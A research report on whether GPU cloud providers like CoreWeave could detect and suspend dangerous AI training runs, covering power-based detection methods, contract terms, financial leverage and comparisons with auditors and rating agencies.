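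The range matters because a legal threshold falls inside it. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the US government, until President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. The threshold was slightly above the computation used to train the largest models of early 2024, and Heim and colleagues note that each new generation generally needs about ten times as much computation as the last. New models from leading labs probably now exceed it routinely.

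Even an exact total of the operations used would be weak evidence of whether a model was dangerous. A lab could use 10²⁶ operations to train one model or a hundred small ones. A smaller model trained on biological data might be more useful for making a weapon than a larger one trained on ordinary text, and better algorithms let labs reach the same ability with less computation. Still, new abilities tend to appear first in the largest models, so the total can help a provider decide which customers to question, though it is not enough to decide whether to stop them.

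### Telling training from other work

Training leaves a physical trace in a cluster's power use. A model in training processes a batch of data, works out how to adjust its parameters, and then updates them. Working out the adjustments takes about twice as much computation as processing the data, and inference doesn't include that step. In a large run, the chips also pause regularly to exchange results, so the whole cluster's power use rises and falls about once a second.

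Earlier classifiers reached about 95% accuracy, but Heim and colleagues doubted this would hold in real data centres, where software and hardware vary more. They also thought a 5% error rate might be too high if each error could lead to a false report to a regulator. Researchers have since built more accurate classifiers and tested them against attempts to evade detection.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that detects training from nine readings Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature, power and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine chip models, it separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises for training and improving the classifier. In the last round, the evader could study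 the previous version of the classifier. The improved version caught 43% to 87% of the training hidden by disguises it had not seen before. It caught at least 99.6% of training spread over several chips, though the largest test used only eight.

This method is poorly suited to bare-metal servers. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer does not control the server's main operating system, but a bare-metal customer usually does. The customer could switch off the readings or send false ones.

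A sensor outside the server avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and took 10 million readings a second. They told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. They also tried four ways of disguising training, testing each on a classifier that had not been trained on it. The classifier caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth, which hid small updates to the model among long stretches of inference. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

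Fitting a probe to every chip in a large cluster would take a lot of work, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, studied a single meter for a whole facility. Their method follows the once-a-second rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate. At that rate, a facility that never trained anything would cause about three false alarms a day.

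The best disguise varied the amount of work in each training step and hid up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computation to train an equally good model. But the power readings came from a model of a data centre, not a real one, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms.

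Kimpson and colleagues imagine a data-centre owner hiding a run from an outside inspector. A neocloud would detect such a run more easily than the inspector, because it owns the building and its customer cannot install batteries to smooth the power supply. The method could become less useful as training and inference grow more alike, a problem that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) raises. Reinforcement learning, for example, mixes the two, because the model produces many answers and learns from their scores.

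A larger limitation is that these methods detect whether a customer is training a model, which a neocloud seldom needs to find out about a major lab. CoreWeave itself announced that OpenAI would use the capacity it rented to train its next models. Power readings could reveal that a customer had secretly trained a model after promising not to, but not whether the run was dangerous.

### How a warning could reach the provider

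The lab would usually learn of a danger first, because it tests the model during training. OpenAI must try to tell CoreWeave within 72 hours about a security incident that affects CoreWeave's service, systems or confidential information, but this duty would not cover alarming test results. OpenAI could share those results voluntarily. Doing so would risk little under the May agreement, because CoreWeave could not suspend the run in response, but OpenAI might worry about leaks or its next order.

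A government might learn of a danger from its own tests or from intelligence work. Under Executive Order 14110, labs reported to the government rather than to their cloud providers, so an official could have known about a training run when the provider did not. An official can warn a provider informally, but only a binding demand would let CoreWeave examine OpenAI's data or suspend its service.

An outside evaluator that tests unfinished models could give the most specific warning. But it would probably have promised the lab confidentiality and might need the lab's permission to speak to the provider.

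Journalists and whistleblowers do not need the lab's permission in the same way, but a provider would find their claims harder to check. It could confirm little more than that a large job was running on the dates they gave. Press reports may also come after the run has finished. CoreWeave's agreement does not treat information as confidential if it is public or if CoreWeave rightfully received it from someone else without restrictions. This exception would normally cover a published article, but it might not cover documents that an employee took without permission.

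### Ignorance and reluctance

A provider will leave the machines running if it doesn't know of a danger, or if it knows but fears losing the customer. Telling these two reasons apart requires evidence of what the provider knew and when, such as a dated warning or its messages to the lab. If a provider received a specific and credible warning during a run and did not ask the lab about it, ignorance would be a poor explanation, because asking takes almost no effort. If it asked and accepted a reassuring answer, it might have been afraid to press further or unable to check it.

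A provider can also choose not to collect information about a customer's run. CoreWeave agreed to collect few statistics about OpenAI's work. Any customer with valuable trade secrets would ask for such limits, and CoreWeave's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes customers in general solely responsible for their own software and data. CoreWeave may also have agreed because it badly wanted the contract, but the limits are only weak evidence that its dependence on OpenAI was the reason.

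Comparing how a provider treats large and small customers would be more informative. If it received equally credible warnings about a large customer and a small one but questioned only the small one, ignorance could not explain the difference. If it suspended only the small one, the reason would be harder to determine, because small customers' contracts give the provider more power to suspend them.

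## Working out what a suspension would cost each side

A provider that received a credible warning about a training run would have to weigh the danger against its own losses. Outsiders can estimate those losses with a simple formula:

provider's cost = F − S − R + D + (p × L) + N

| Term | Meaning | How well outsiders know it |
|---|---|---|
| F | Fees the customer no longer owes | Fairly well, from its share of revenue |
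| S | Costs the provider avoids, mainly electricity | Roughly |
| R | Income from renting the chips to someone else | Zero during a suspension, uncertain after a termination |
| D | Damages and legal costs | Poorly, because CoreWeave has redacted the liability caps |
| p × L | The chance of a loan default times its cost | Poorly |
| N | Profit and financing lost because the customer places fewer orders | Hardly at all |

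### A customer that supplies 30% of revenue

CoreWeave's largest customer supplied 30% of the company's $3,661 million in revenue in the September 2026 quarter, or about $1,098 million by Sean's calculation. That is about $11.9 million a day over the 92-day quarter. The customer's total exceeded CoreWeave's net interest expense of $846 million. The customer is unnamed and the suspension is hypothetical.

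During a suspension, CoreWeave would save mainly on electricity. It had 1.5 to 1.7 gigawatts of power running during the quarter. If the customer used 30% of that around the clock, at an assumed price of $70 per megawatt-hour, that electricity cost CoreWeave about $0.8 million a day. CoreWeave would still have to pay interest, staff and rent on its buildings, so it would save only about 7 cents for each dollar of fees it lost.

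If CoreWeave had no right to suspend, the customer could claim the extra cost of renting other chips as damages, unless its contract rules that out, as Meta's does. CoreWeave's managers said they raised prices by about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, according to Global Data Center Hub. If a customer that had been paying June prices could find replacements, it would therefore pay about 37.5% more for them, or an extra $4.5 million a day.

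| | 7-day pause | 90-day suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Fees lost | $84m | $1,074m |
| Electricity saved | $6m | $72m |
| **Cost with a right to suspend** | **$78m** | **$1,002m** |
| Damages without that right | $31m | $403m |
| **Cost without a right to suspend** | **$109m** | **$1,405m** |

The two sides might settle by adding the lost days to the end of the contract. CoreWeave would then receive the fees late instead of losing them. At 7.9% a year, the average interest rate on its debt, receiving the $1,074 million four years late would cost it about $280 million. Its loan payments would still be due on the original dates.

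### Defaults and the customer's next order

The table leaves out the last two terms of the formula, which could be larger than the others. A 7-day pause would probably not cause a default, since even the loan behind OpenAI's contract seems to allow about two weeks without billing. A 90-day suspension would breach that loan's monthly test unless the parent company added cash.

Suppose a default forced CoreWeave to replace a $5 billion loan at 9% interest with one at 16%. Some of its bonds recently yielded more than that, according to Wheatley. The new loan would add $350 million a year in interest, so a 10% chance of default would have an expected cost of $35 million a year. However, lenders can pursue the parent company for $41.6 billion of CoreWeave's $46.9 billion in debt. If those loans also went into default, CoreWeave might not survive, and even a small chance of that would outweigh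 the lost fees.

The customer could also stop helping to pay for new data centres. Global Data Center Hub reports that CoreWeave expected roughly $9 billion in advances by February 2027, including more than $3 billion for infrastructure already running. If the 30% customer was due to supply 30% of the $9 billion and withheld it for a year, CoreWeave would have to find $2.7 billion elsewhere. Borrowing that amount at 16% interest would cost $432 million, about five times the fees lost in a 7-day pause.

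A wrongful suspension might give a customer a legal excuse to withhold money it had already promised. Other customers might hesitate to pay in advance if they thought CoreWeave could cut them off too.

### Termination and declining a new order

The cost of a termination to CoreWeave depends mainly on what the next customers would pay. Suppose the contract had four years left at the September rate, worth $17.6 billion in fees, and CoreWeave needed three months to find and connect new customers. At unchanged prices, it would lose one quarter's fees, or $1.1 billion. The new customers would have to pay about 7% more than the old one to make up for the empty quarter. Over the four years, CoreWeave would gain $3.0 billion if they paid 25% more and lose $5.2 billion if they paid 25% less.

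Damages could turn that gain into a loss. If CoreWeave had no right to terminate and the old customer had to pay 25% more elsewhere for four years, the customer would pay an extra $4.4 billion. Whether CoreWeave had to cover that much would depend on the contract's cap on liability.

Declining a new order would cost much less. In CoreWeave's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Agrawal said that several customers wanted each GPU the company brought online, and that it was already choosing among them. If turning down an order worth $1 billion a year left the chips idle for an extra month, CoreWeave would lose about $83 million in revenue, roughly what it would lose by pausing service to its largest customer for 7 days.

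### Whether CoreWeave has enough cash

At the end of June 2026, CoreWeave had more than $6.9 billion in cash, restricted cash and marketable securities, almost five times the cost of a wrongful 90-day suspension. That ratio overstates how safe the company was, because restricted cash is set aside for particular purposes and CoreWeave spent $9.4 billion on equipment in the following quarter. At that rate, $6.9 billion would last about 67 days without new financing.

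CoreWeave's operations generated $1,975 million in cash in the September quarter, including the effect of $2,127 million in customer advances. Without the advances, its operations would have used $152 million, partly because customers' unpaid bills rose by $1.7 billion. The company could absorb the lost fees by buying equipment more slowly, but it has promised much of that equipment to other customers.

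If Meta stopped paying under the contract that reportedly backs DDTL 4.0, a 7-day pause would use about 8% of that loan's three-month reserve, and a 90-day suspension would use nearly all of it. The reserve would not help in a dispute with a customer whose contract backs a different loan, and the 30% customer may have no connection with DDTL 4.0.

### Whether scarce chips give the provider the upper hand

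If other customers are waiting for every chip, a neocloud should be able to replace a lab it refuses. There is strong evidence that chips are scarce. In August 2026, CoreWeave had sold out of most of its older chips as well as its current ones. It had recently rented out A100s, which were introduced in 2020, under a contract that lasts into 2029. By November, its managers were reporting that prices for older chips were 30% to 50% higher than in the June quarter.

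These are managers' statements to investors, not an independent price index, and managers benefit from making demand look strong. CoreWeave's revenue does not yet confirm a large price rise. Revenue grew 42% between the June and September quarters, but the company's average running power also grew by roughly 40%, because much of the power added in the June quarter came on in that quarter's last month. Most customers were probably still paying older, lower contract prices, which would make replacing one of them with a new customer more profitable.

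But during a suspension the chips stay reserved for the lab, so the cloud can't rent them to a waiting customer. After a termination, the cure and transition periods in a contract like OpenAI's would also delay renting them to someone else.

Lenders may also have to approve the new customer. Scarcity should make them more willing to agree, and they have already accepted shorter contracts as backing for the DDTL 5.5 loan. CoreWeave completed that loan at its full size during what Agrawal called one of the year's most disrupted weeks for credit. But lenders asked to approve a replacement customer in the middle of a dispute might charge more or take weeks to decide.

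Losing the 30% customer would also leave CoreWeave with probably about half a gigawatt of capacity to fill. It added only about 200 megawatts of running power in the September quarter. CoreWeave could use some of the free chips for its own inference service, but that would replace little of the lost revenue. It expected the service to be earning at least $250 million a year by the end of 2026, compared with about $4.4 billion from the departing customer. It would need several large buyers, and Global Data Center Hub warns that today's high prices will end when supply catches up.

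A provider therefore benefits most from scarcity when it declines a new order or a renewal. Agrawal said that very little of CoreWeave's fleet was coming up for renewal, so its position is strongest with customers that want more chips.

### What the lab would lose

A suspension would cost the lab mainly time:

lab's cost = (days lost × value of a day) + repeated work + extra rent − fees saved − damages received

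Repeating lost work would cost the lab little, because it could resume from its latest checkpoint, or saved copy of the model. Long runs are often interrupted anyway. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, yet the run still made progress more than 90% of the time. If the 30% customer saved a checkpoint every hour, a sudden suspension would waste at most an hour's work, worth about $0.5 million in rent.

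The lab would need a copy of the latest checkpoint outside the suspended account, because a suspension could also cut off its access to storage. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion parameters takes up roughly 14 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in about 20 minutes. The training data may take longer to move, and finding and setting up thousands of connected chips would usually take longest.

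The lab's loss from each day of delay depends on how much the new model would earn. Suppose the lab expected it to bring in an extra $10 billion a year, after the cost of running it. Each day's delay would lose the lab about $27 million but save it $12 million in fees. A 7-day pause would therefore cost the lab about $108 million, while CoreWeave would lose $78 million if the suspension was allowed. The two losses would be equal if the model earned about $8.4 billion a year.

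These figures assume that the run stops for the whole suspension. If the lab could move the run to other machines, it would lose only the time it took to restart, plus the value of whatever work the run displaced. The lab would displace its least urgent work, such as small experiments, so losing a tenth of its chips might barely delay its most important run.

### How easily OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta could move a run

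OpenAI relies on CoreWeave for only a small part of its planned computing power. In autumn 2025 it agreed to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon, and reportedly $300 billion from Oracle. Its three CoreWeave contracts, worth up to $22.4 billion, came to less than 4% of the combined total. The contracts cover different periods and many of the data centres had not been built yet, so CoreWeave's share of the chips OpenAI could use immediately was probably higher.

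Anthropic buys computing capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as from CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale. It also uses several kinds of chip, including Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. This gives it more alternatives, but a training run designed for Nvidia's GPUs may need different software on another kind of chip, and Anthropic's engineers would have to check that training still worked the same way. Moving the run to another supplier's Nvidia chips would be simpler.

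Meta could move a run to its own data centres without asking any supplier, but it would have to interrupt other work if they were full.

All three labs appear less dependent on CoreWeave than CoreWeave is on its largest customer, but their total capacity may overstate how easily they could move elsewhere. A large run generally needs many chips close together on a fast network, so a lab with ten medium-sized clusters may have nowhere to put a run designed for a single huge cluster. CoreWeave would have the most power over a lab that was using its site because no other was large enough.

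### When a threat to suspend would work

Suppose CoreWeave asked a lab to pause a run for a week so that an outside evaluator could test the model, and threatened a 30-day suspension if the lab refused. A lab that needed a month to find other machines would lose 7 days by agreeing and 30 by refusing, so it should agree. A lab that could move the run in 3 days would lose less time by refusing.

The lab would also have to believe the threat. Suspending the 30% customer for 30 days would cost CoreWeave about $334 million in fees, net of savings on electricity and not counting any damages or lost orders. A lab that knew this might expect CoreWeave to give in early. A threat of a 7-day pause would be more believable because CoreWeave could afford to carry it out.

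When a provider and a lab depend on each other, the provider's threat to suspend service is most credible if the lab has nowhere else to run the model and the provider can hold out longer than the lab can tolerate the delay. Both would lose millions of dollars a day during such a suspension, so they would have good reason to settle quickly. A modest request, such as an answer to a safety question or a few days of testing, would make it easier to settle.

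A longer suspension usually favours the lab, though. With each day, the lab is more likely to find other machines, and the provider comes closer to failing a loan test. The provider therefore has the most influence at the start of a suspension, before the lab has moved to other machines.

If the provider only wants to delay a dangerous run, it may not need the lab's agreement. Even a lab with several suppliers could lose a few days moving the run, which might give an evaluator or a government time to act. But once the run has moved, the original provider can no longer stop it and may still lose the lab's future business.

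Lambda would have less influence over Anthropic than CoreWeave has over a lab with no alternative supplier. Anthropic's contract makes up 70% of Lambda's backlog, and Anthropic has at least five other suppliers.

### How much depends on the customer's share

A longer suspension becomes dangerous for the provider if it can no longer pay its interest. One way to estimate when that would happen starts with adjusted EBITDA, a company's earnings before subtracting interest, tax, the falling value of its equipment and some other costs. CoreWeave's adjusted EBITDA was 59% of revenue in the June 2026 quarter. At the same margin, it would have been about $2,160 million in the September quarter, leaving $1,314 million after interest.

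The table shows what CoreWeave would have had left if a customer's fees had stopped for the whole quarter and its electricity bill had fallen by an amount equal to 7% of those fees. It leaves out damages, loan repayments and the reactions of other customers.

| Customer's share of revenue | Fees per day | Fees lost in 7 days | Fees lost in 90 days | Left after interest, full quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
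| 5% | $2.0m | $14m | $179m | $1,144m |
| 30% | $11.9m | $84m | $1,074m | $293m |
| 67% | $26.7m | $187m | $2,400m | −$967m |

CoreWeave could have lost any one customer that supplied less than about 39% of its revenue and still paid its interest. Its forecasts for the December quarter give almost the same limit, because it expects both revenue and interest to rise. It could afford a 7-day suspension even of a customer that supplied 67% of its revenue, so a large customer's share of revenue is not enough to explain why a provider would never try a short suspension.

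Loan repayments make a long suspension much riskier. CoreWeave has $11.0 billion of principal due in 2027. That averages $2.75 billion a quarter, about twice what it had left after interest when every customer was paying. It already needs new loans, customer advances or money from shareholders to make these repayments. Lenders would probably ignore a dispute with a 5% customer, but if a dispute with a 30% customer led them to refuse refinancing, CoreWeave could run out of money even though it could still pay its interest.

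CoreWeave was in a weaker position in the September 2025 quarter, when one customer actually supplied 67% of its revenue, about $915 million. At the same 59% margin, its earnings without that customer would not have covered any of its $310 million in interest.

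## What past refusals and studies of other gatekeepers show

As of early December 2026, no neocloud was publicly known to have suspended or refused a large lab's training run on safety grounds. The neoclouds' public rules don't provide for doing so, though some contain general wording that a provider could try to apply to a dangerous run.

CoreWeave's acceptable use policy dates from September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and does not mention model training. It lets the company investigate suspected violations but places it under "no obligation" to do so. Under its public terms of service, CoreWeave may also read and disclose a customer's information to protect public safety. Nebius' policy of March 2025 does not mention training either. If a customer violates it, Nebius may copy the working memory of the customer's virtual machines, which could reveal far more about a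 training run than power readings. The acceptable use policy of Fluidstack, a neocloud founded in Britain, bans activities that are "deceptive or harmful to others".

The closest match is in Crusoe's public terms (2026), which took effect in July. They ban "High Risk Activities", such as weaponry and nuclear facilities, in which the use or failure of the service "would reasonably be expected to lead to death, personal injury" or damage to property or the environment. Crusoe gives customers 24 hours to correct an ordinary policy violation, but it can suspend them immediately for a high-risk activity.

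Crusoe could try to apply this rule to a model that was learning to design weapons, but it would have to argue that it reasonably expected harm, not just that it feared it. Google's cloud terms define high-risk activities in almost the same words, so Crusoe probably adopted a standard clause meant for hospitals and air traffic control. Crusoe can also end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice. Its largest customers have probably negotiated different terms.

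### SpaceX's warning to Anthropic

SpaceX came closest to making a public threat. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* describes SpaceX as a rocket company that became a neocloud, although it also runs a satellite network and trains its own Grok models.

In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic a data centre called Colossus 1, with about 220,000 Nvidia chips. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, wrote on X that the company reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. He also wrote that SpaceX would supply computing power to AI companies that were taking the right steps to make AI good for humanity (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). The press release did not mention a right to reclaim the chips, and it was unclear whether the contract did (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic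 ‘evil’ 3 months ago*).

SpaceX may not need such a clause. Either company could end the original deal on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX told the US securities regulator it could use this right without adverse contractual consequences and easily find other uses for the chips. Musk said the short term was SpaceX's idea.

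SpaceX kept this right even though it came to depend heavily on Anthropic. One customer, which press reports identify as Anthropic, supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the September 2026 quarter, or about $5.03 billion. That is a larger share than CoreWeave's biggest customer supplies. A supplier can therefore depend heavily on a lab and still keep a right to leave. SpaceX may have found this easier than CoreWeave because it had already built Colossus 1 for its own models. It did not need a long contract to persuade lenders to fund construction, and it could use the chips itself if Anthropic left.

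But the exit is too slow to stop most training runs, and it became slower as the deal grew. Under the June terms, either side could give notice from about August. By October, Anthropic had agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity. Neither side could now give notice until January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other, so Anthropic could keep the first group of chips until at least April 2027, even if SpaceX objected to its models.

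Musk's motives would also be hard to judge, because Grok competes with Anthropic's Claude. Willison presumes that Musk would decide what counted as harming humanity, and sees this as a new supply risk for Anthropic. When reports in November suggested that Anthropic might leave after mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but he expected the opposite, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). SpaceX gave up nothing by saying this, and it has not cut Anthropic off.

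### Why silence is weak evidence

The lack of known refusals would reveal a lot about neoclouds' willingness to refuse only if they had often had a reason to do so. A simple model shows why:

chance of no public refusal = (1 − r × v)ⁿ

Here n is the number of credible warnings a provider receives, r is the chance that it refuses after each warning, and v is the chance that a refusal becomes public. Suppose that half of all refusals become public, that a willing provider refuses after half of its warnings, and that a reluctant one refuses after 5%.

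| Credible warnings | No public refusal, willing provider | No public refusal, reluctant provider | How strongly silence favours reluctance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | Not at all |
| 2 | 56% | 95% | 1.7 to 1 |
| 20 | 0.3% | 60% | 190 to 1 |

The true number of warnings is probably close to the top of the table. Labs have little reason to share alarming test results, and OpenAI and Anthropic have bought directly from CoreWeave for less than two years.

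Many refusals would also stay private. A provider that asked a lab about its safety tests, or turned down an order because it disliked the answer, would have no duty to disclose this, and doing so might breach a confidentiality agreement.

A lab may also pause training first, which leaves the provider nothing to refuse. OpenAI paused some training runs in August 2026, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity concerns prompt OpenAI to pause some AI training runs*.

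The hyperscalers Amazon, Google and Microsoft depend much less than neoclouds do on any one lab for their income, yet none of them appears to have stopped a major lab's training run on safety grounds either. This makes it harder to attribute the neoclouds' lack of refusals to their dependence. The comparison is imperfect, because all three hyperscalers have invested in labs and would lose money if those labs fell behind.

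### Customers that suppliers did cut off

Cloud companies have cut off other customers because of the harm those customers might do. The table compares three well-known cases with that of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

| Supplier and customer | Customer's share of supplier's revenue | Trigger | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and WikiLeaks, 2010 | Negligible | Publication of secret US diplomatic cables | WikiLeaks quickly moved to servers in Europe |
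| Amazon and Parler, 2021 | About 0.008% of its cloud revenue | Violent posts around the attack on the US Capitol | Parler was offline for about five weeks |
| Microsoft and an Israeli military unit, 2025 | Below 0.02% | Press reports of mass surveillance | The unit had reportedly moved its data already |
| TSMC and Huawei, 2020 | About 14% | US export rules | TSMC sold the capacity to others |

Amazon removed WikiLeaks a day after Senator Joe Lieberman's staff had asked about the site. Amazon denied that the inquiry was the reason, and said WikiLeaks did not own the rights to the cables and could not have checked 250,000 of them carefully enough to avoid putting people in danger. No court had ordered the removal, so Amazon relied on its own judgement of the danger and its ordinary terms of service.

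Parler, a social network popular with Donald Trump's supporters, had more warning. In the weeks before the suspension, Amazon had sent it 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued, arguing that Amazon owed it 30 days' notice. Ten days later, Judge Barbara Rothstein declined to order Amazon to restore the service, partly because the contract allowed immediate suspension for a breach and partly because of the public interest. A neocloud that suspended a lab might also gain some days before a judge ruled, but CoreWeave would have a weaker case against OpenAI because their May 2025 agreement lacks a clause allowing immediate suspension for a breach.

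A provider can act on a warning without reading the customer's data, as Microsoft did in 2025. On 6 August the *Guardian* and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate. The investigators checked the reports against Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts and internal messages, and found evidence that supported parts of the reporting. Microsoft then disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services but continued its other work for the Israeli military.

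The process took seven weeks, long enough for many training runs to finish. The *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data within days of the first article. The process also depended on journalists and their sources. An earlier Microsoft review, published in May, had found no evidence that the military was using the company's technology to harm people.

None of these three customers provided much of the cloud company's revenue. Parler reportedly paid Amazon about $300,000 a month, when Amazon's cloud business had revenue of $45 billion a year. The largest customer's share of CoreWeave's revenue is nearly 4,000 times Parler's share of Amazon's cloud revenue. The share given for Microsoft covers the whole Israeli defence ministry and is based on a three-year contract that the Associated Press valued at $133 million. The cases show that cloud companies will refuse a customer when it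 costs them little, but not what they would do if it cost them a third of their revenue.

TSMC gave up a much larger customer when it stopped accepting Huawei's orders in May 2020 and stopped shipping to it that September. TSMC's revenue still rose by about 31% in dollars that year, because other companies wanted the capacity. This supports the view that a shortage makes a large customer easier to replace. But US rules had left TSMC little choice, so its decision is poor evidence of what a supplier would do voluntarily. It is hard to find a clear example, in any industry, of a supplier that chose on safety grounds to refuse a customer it depended on.

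### Auditors and their largest clients

Auditors and credit rating agencies offer better evidence on how gatekeepers treat large customers, because both judge companies that pay them and researchers can compare thousands of their decisions. An auditor checks a company's accounts and can refuse to approve them. It can also add a going-concern warning, which means it seriously doubts the company will survive the next year. Such a warning can frighten lenders, so managers have a strong reason to replace an auditor that is considering one.

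In *Does Size Matter?*, Reynolds and Francis (2001) examined several thousand American companies audited by the five largest accounting firms in 1996. They compared each client with others served by the same local office, because a client that hardly matters to a worldwide firm can be very important to the partners in one city. If dependence made auditors lenient, an office's largest clients should have received fewer going-concern warnings and been freer to raise their reported profits through optimistic estimates.

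Reynolds and Francis found that the auditors were stricter with larger clients, not more lenient. They suggest that a large client's failure exposes the auditor to bigger lawsuits and more damage to its reputation, and that this risk outweighs the fees.

Later studies mostly reached the same conclusion. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, studied 1,158 American companies in financial trouble. Those that paid their auditor more for other services, such as consulting, were no less likely to receive a going-concern warning. But Blay and Geiger (2013), in *Auditor Fees and Auditor Independence*, found signs of leniency towards clients that went on to pay higher fees. All these studies compare existing clients, so they cannot rule out that auditors avoid large clients they would have to criticise.

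Arthur Andersen's work for the energy company Enron is the best-known counterexample. Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, less than 1% of the firm's worldwide revenue but a far larger share of its Houston office's. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen collapsed the following year. The threat of lawsuits did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts, but the aftermath gave other auditors a powerful reason to be strict.

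Evidence from China suggests that liability changes auditors' behaviour. Chen, Sun and Wu (2010), in *Client Importance, Institutional Improvements, and Audit Quality in China*, found that between 1995 and 2000 individual auditors were less likely to criticise the accounts of clients that mattered more to them. This leniency disappeared between 2001 and 2004, after China made it easier to punish and sue auditors. Other reforms in the same years may have contributed, but the clients' importance alone could not explain the change.

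### Credit ratings for large issuers

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower or the bank selling the debt usually pays for the rating. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) compared mortgage-backed securities sold by large and small issuers between 2000 and 2006. These securities pay investors from repayments on a pool of home loans. If agencies treated all issuers alike, similar securities with the same rating should have performed about equally well.

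Prices of top-rated securities from large issuers later fell further than those from small issuers, mainly for securities sold in the boom years of 2004 to 2006. Investors had demanded higher interest on large issuers' securities from the start, which suggests they already suspected the ratings were generous. He, Qian and Strahan conclude that rating agencies probably favoured the issuers that brought them the most business. But their evidence is indirect, because large issuers may have sold worse loans in ways that neither the agencies nor the researchers could measure.

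Efing and Hau (2015), in *Structured Debt Ratings*, examined more than 6,500 ratings of European securities backed by mortgages and other loans. They found that issuers that gave an agency more business received better ratings than the quality of their securities justified. This makes hidden differences in later performance a less convincing explanation.

A study of ordinary company bonds had a different result. Covitz and Harrison (2003), in *Testing Conflicts of Interest at Bond Ratings Agencies with Market Anticipation*, looked for signs that agencies delayed bad news to please issuers. They found that the agencies' concern for their reputation seemed to matter more. One likely reason is that thousands of companies issue bonds, so each supplies only a small part of an agency's income. By contrast, a few banks issued many of the mortgage securities, and CoreWeave's market looks more like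 that one.

### An experiment that changed who paid

The studies of auditors and ratings cannot easily separate the effect of payment from other differences between large and small clients. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat came closer to doing so, by studying 473 industrial plants that had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

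Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned auditors at random to about half of the plants and paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. They also had other inspectors repeat some measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

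These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The same kind of auditor can therefore behave very differently under different rules. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the result does not show how much the new source of payment and the repeated measurements each contributed to the improvement.

### Which result fits neoclouds better

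The findings differ largely because the gatekeepers faced different consequences for being lenient. The table compares American auditors, rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, and neoclouds.

| | Auditors | Rating agencies before 2008 | Neoclouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability for leniency | High, because investors can sue | Low, because courts often protected ratings as opinions | Probably low, and OpenAI has promised to cover many claims |
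| Liability for refusing | Usually low | Usually low | Potentially very high |
| Source of reputation | Credible judgement | Credible judgement | Reliable service |
| Professional duty to refuse | Yes, under auditing standards | Weak | None |
| Visibility of failure | High when an approved company goes bankrupt | Low until many loans fail together | Low, because the public would probably blame the lab |

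Liability is the clearest difference between auditors and neoclouds. Investors can sue an auditor that approves false accounts, while an auditor that refuses to approve them usually loses only the client. CoreWeave's position with OpenAI is nearly the opposite, because OpenAI's indemnity would protect CoreWeave if it let a dangerous run continue, but not if it stopped one.

Auditors also have a professional duty that helps them resist a client, because they can say the standards leave them no choice. Their international code of ethics limits how much they can depend on one client. If a listed client supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years in a row, the firm must tell the client's board and arrange an outside review. After five such years, it must generally resign. CoreWeave's two largest customers each supply well over 15% of its revenue, and no similar rule applies to it.

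Reputation also affects auditors and neoclouds differently. An auditor known for approving anything would have little to sell, because investors would ignore its reports. A neocloud sells reliable machines, so a reputation for stopping training runs could drive labs away. A disaster linked to a model trained on its chips might change that, much as Enron's bankruptcy changed auditing, but the provider would have to fear such a disaster before one happened.

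The results on mortgage ratings therefore apply to neoclouds better than the results on American auditors do. Rating agencies had a few large repeat customers, little liability and no strong duty to refuse, and they apparently became lenient. A neocloud has even weaker reasons to be strict, because nobody pays it to judge its customers.

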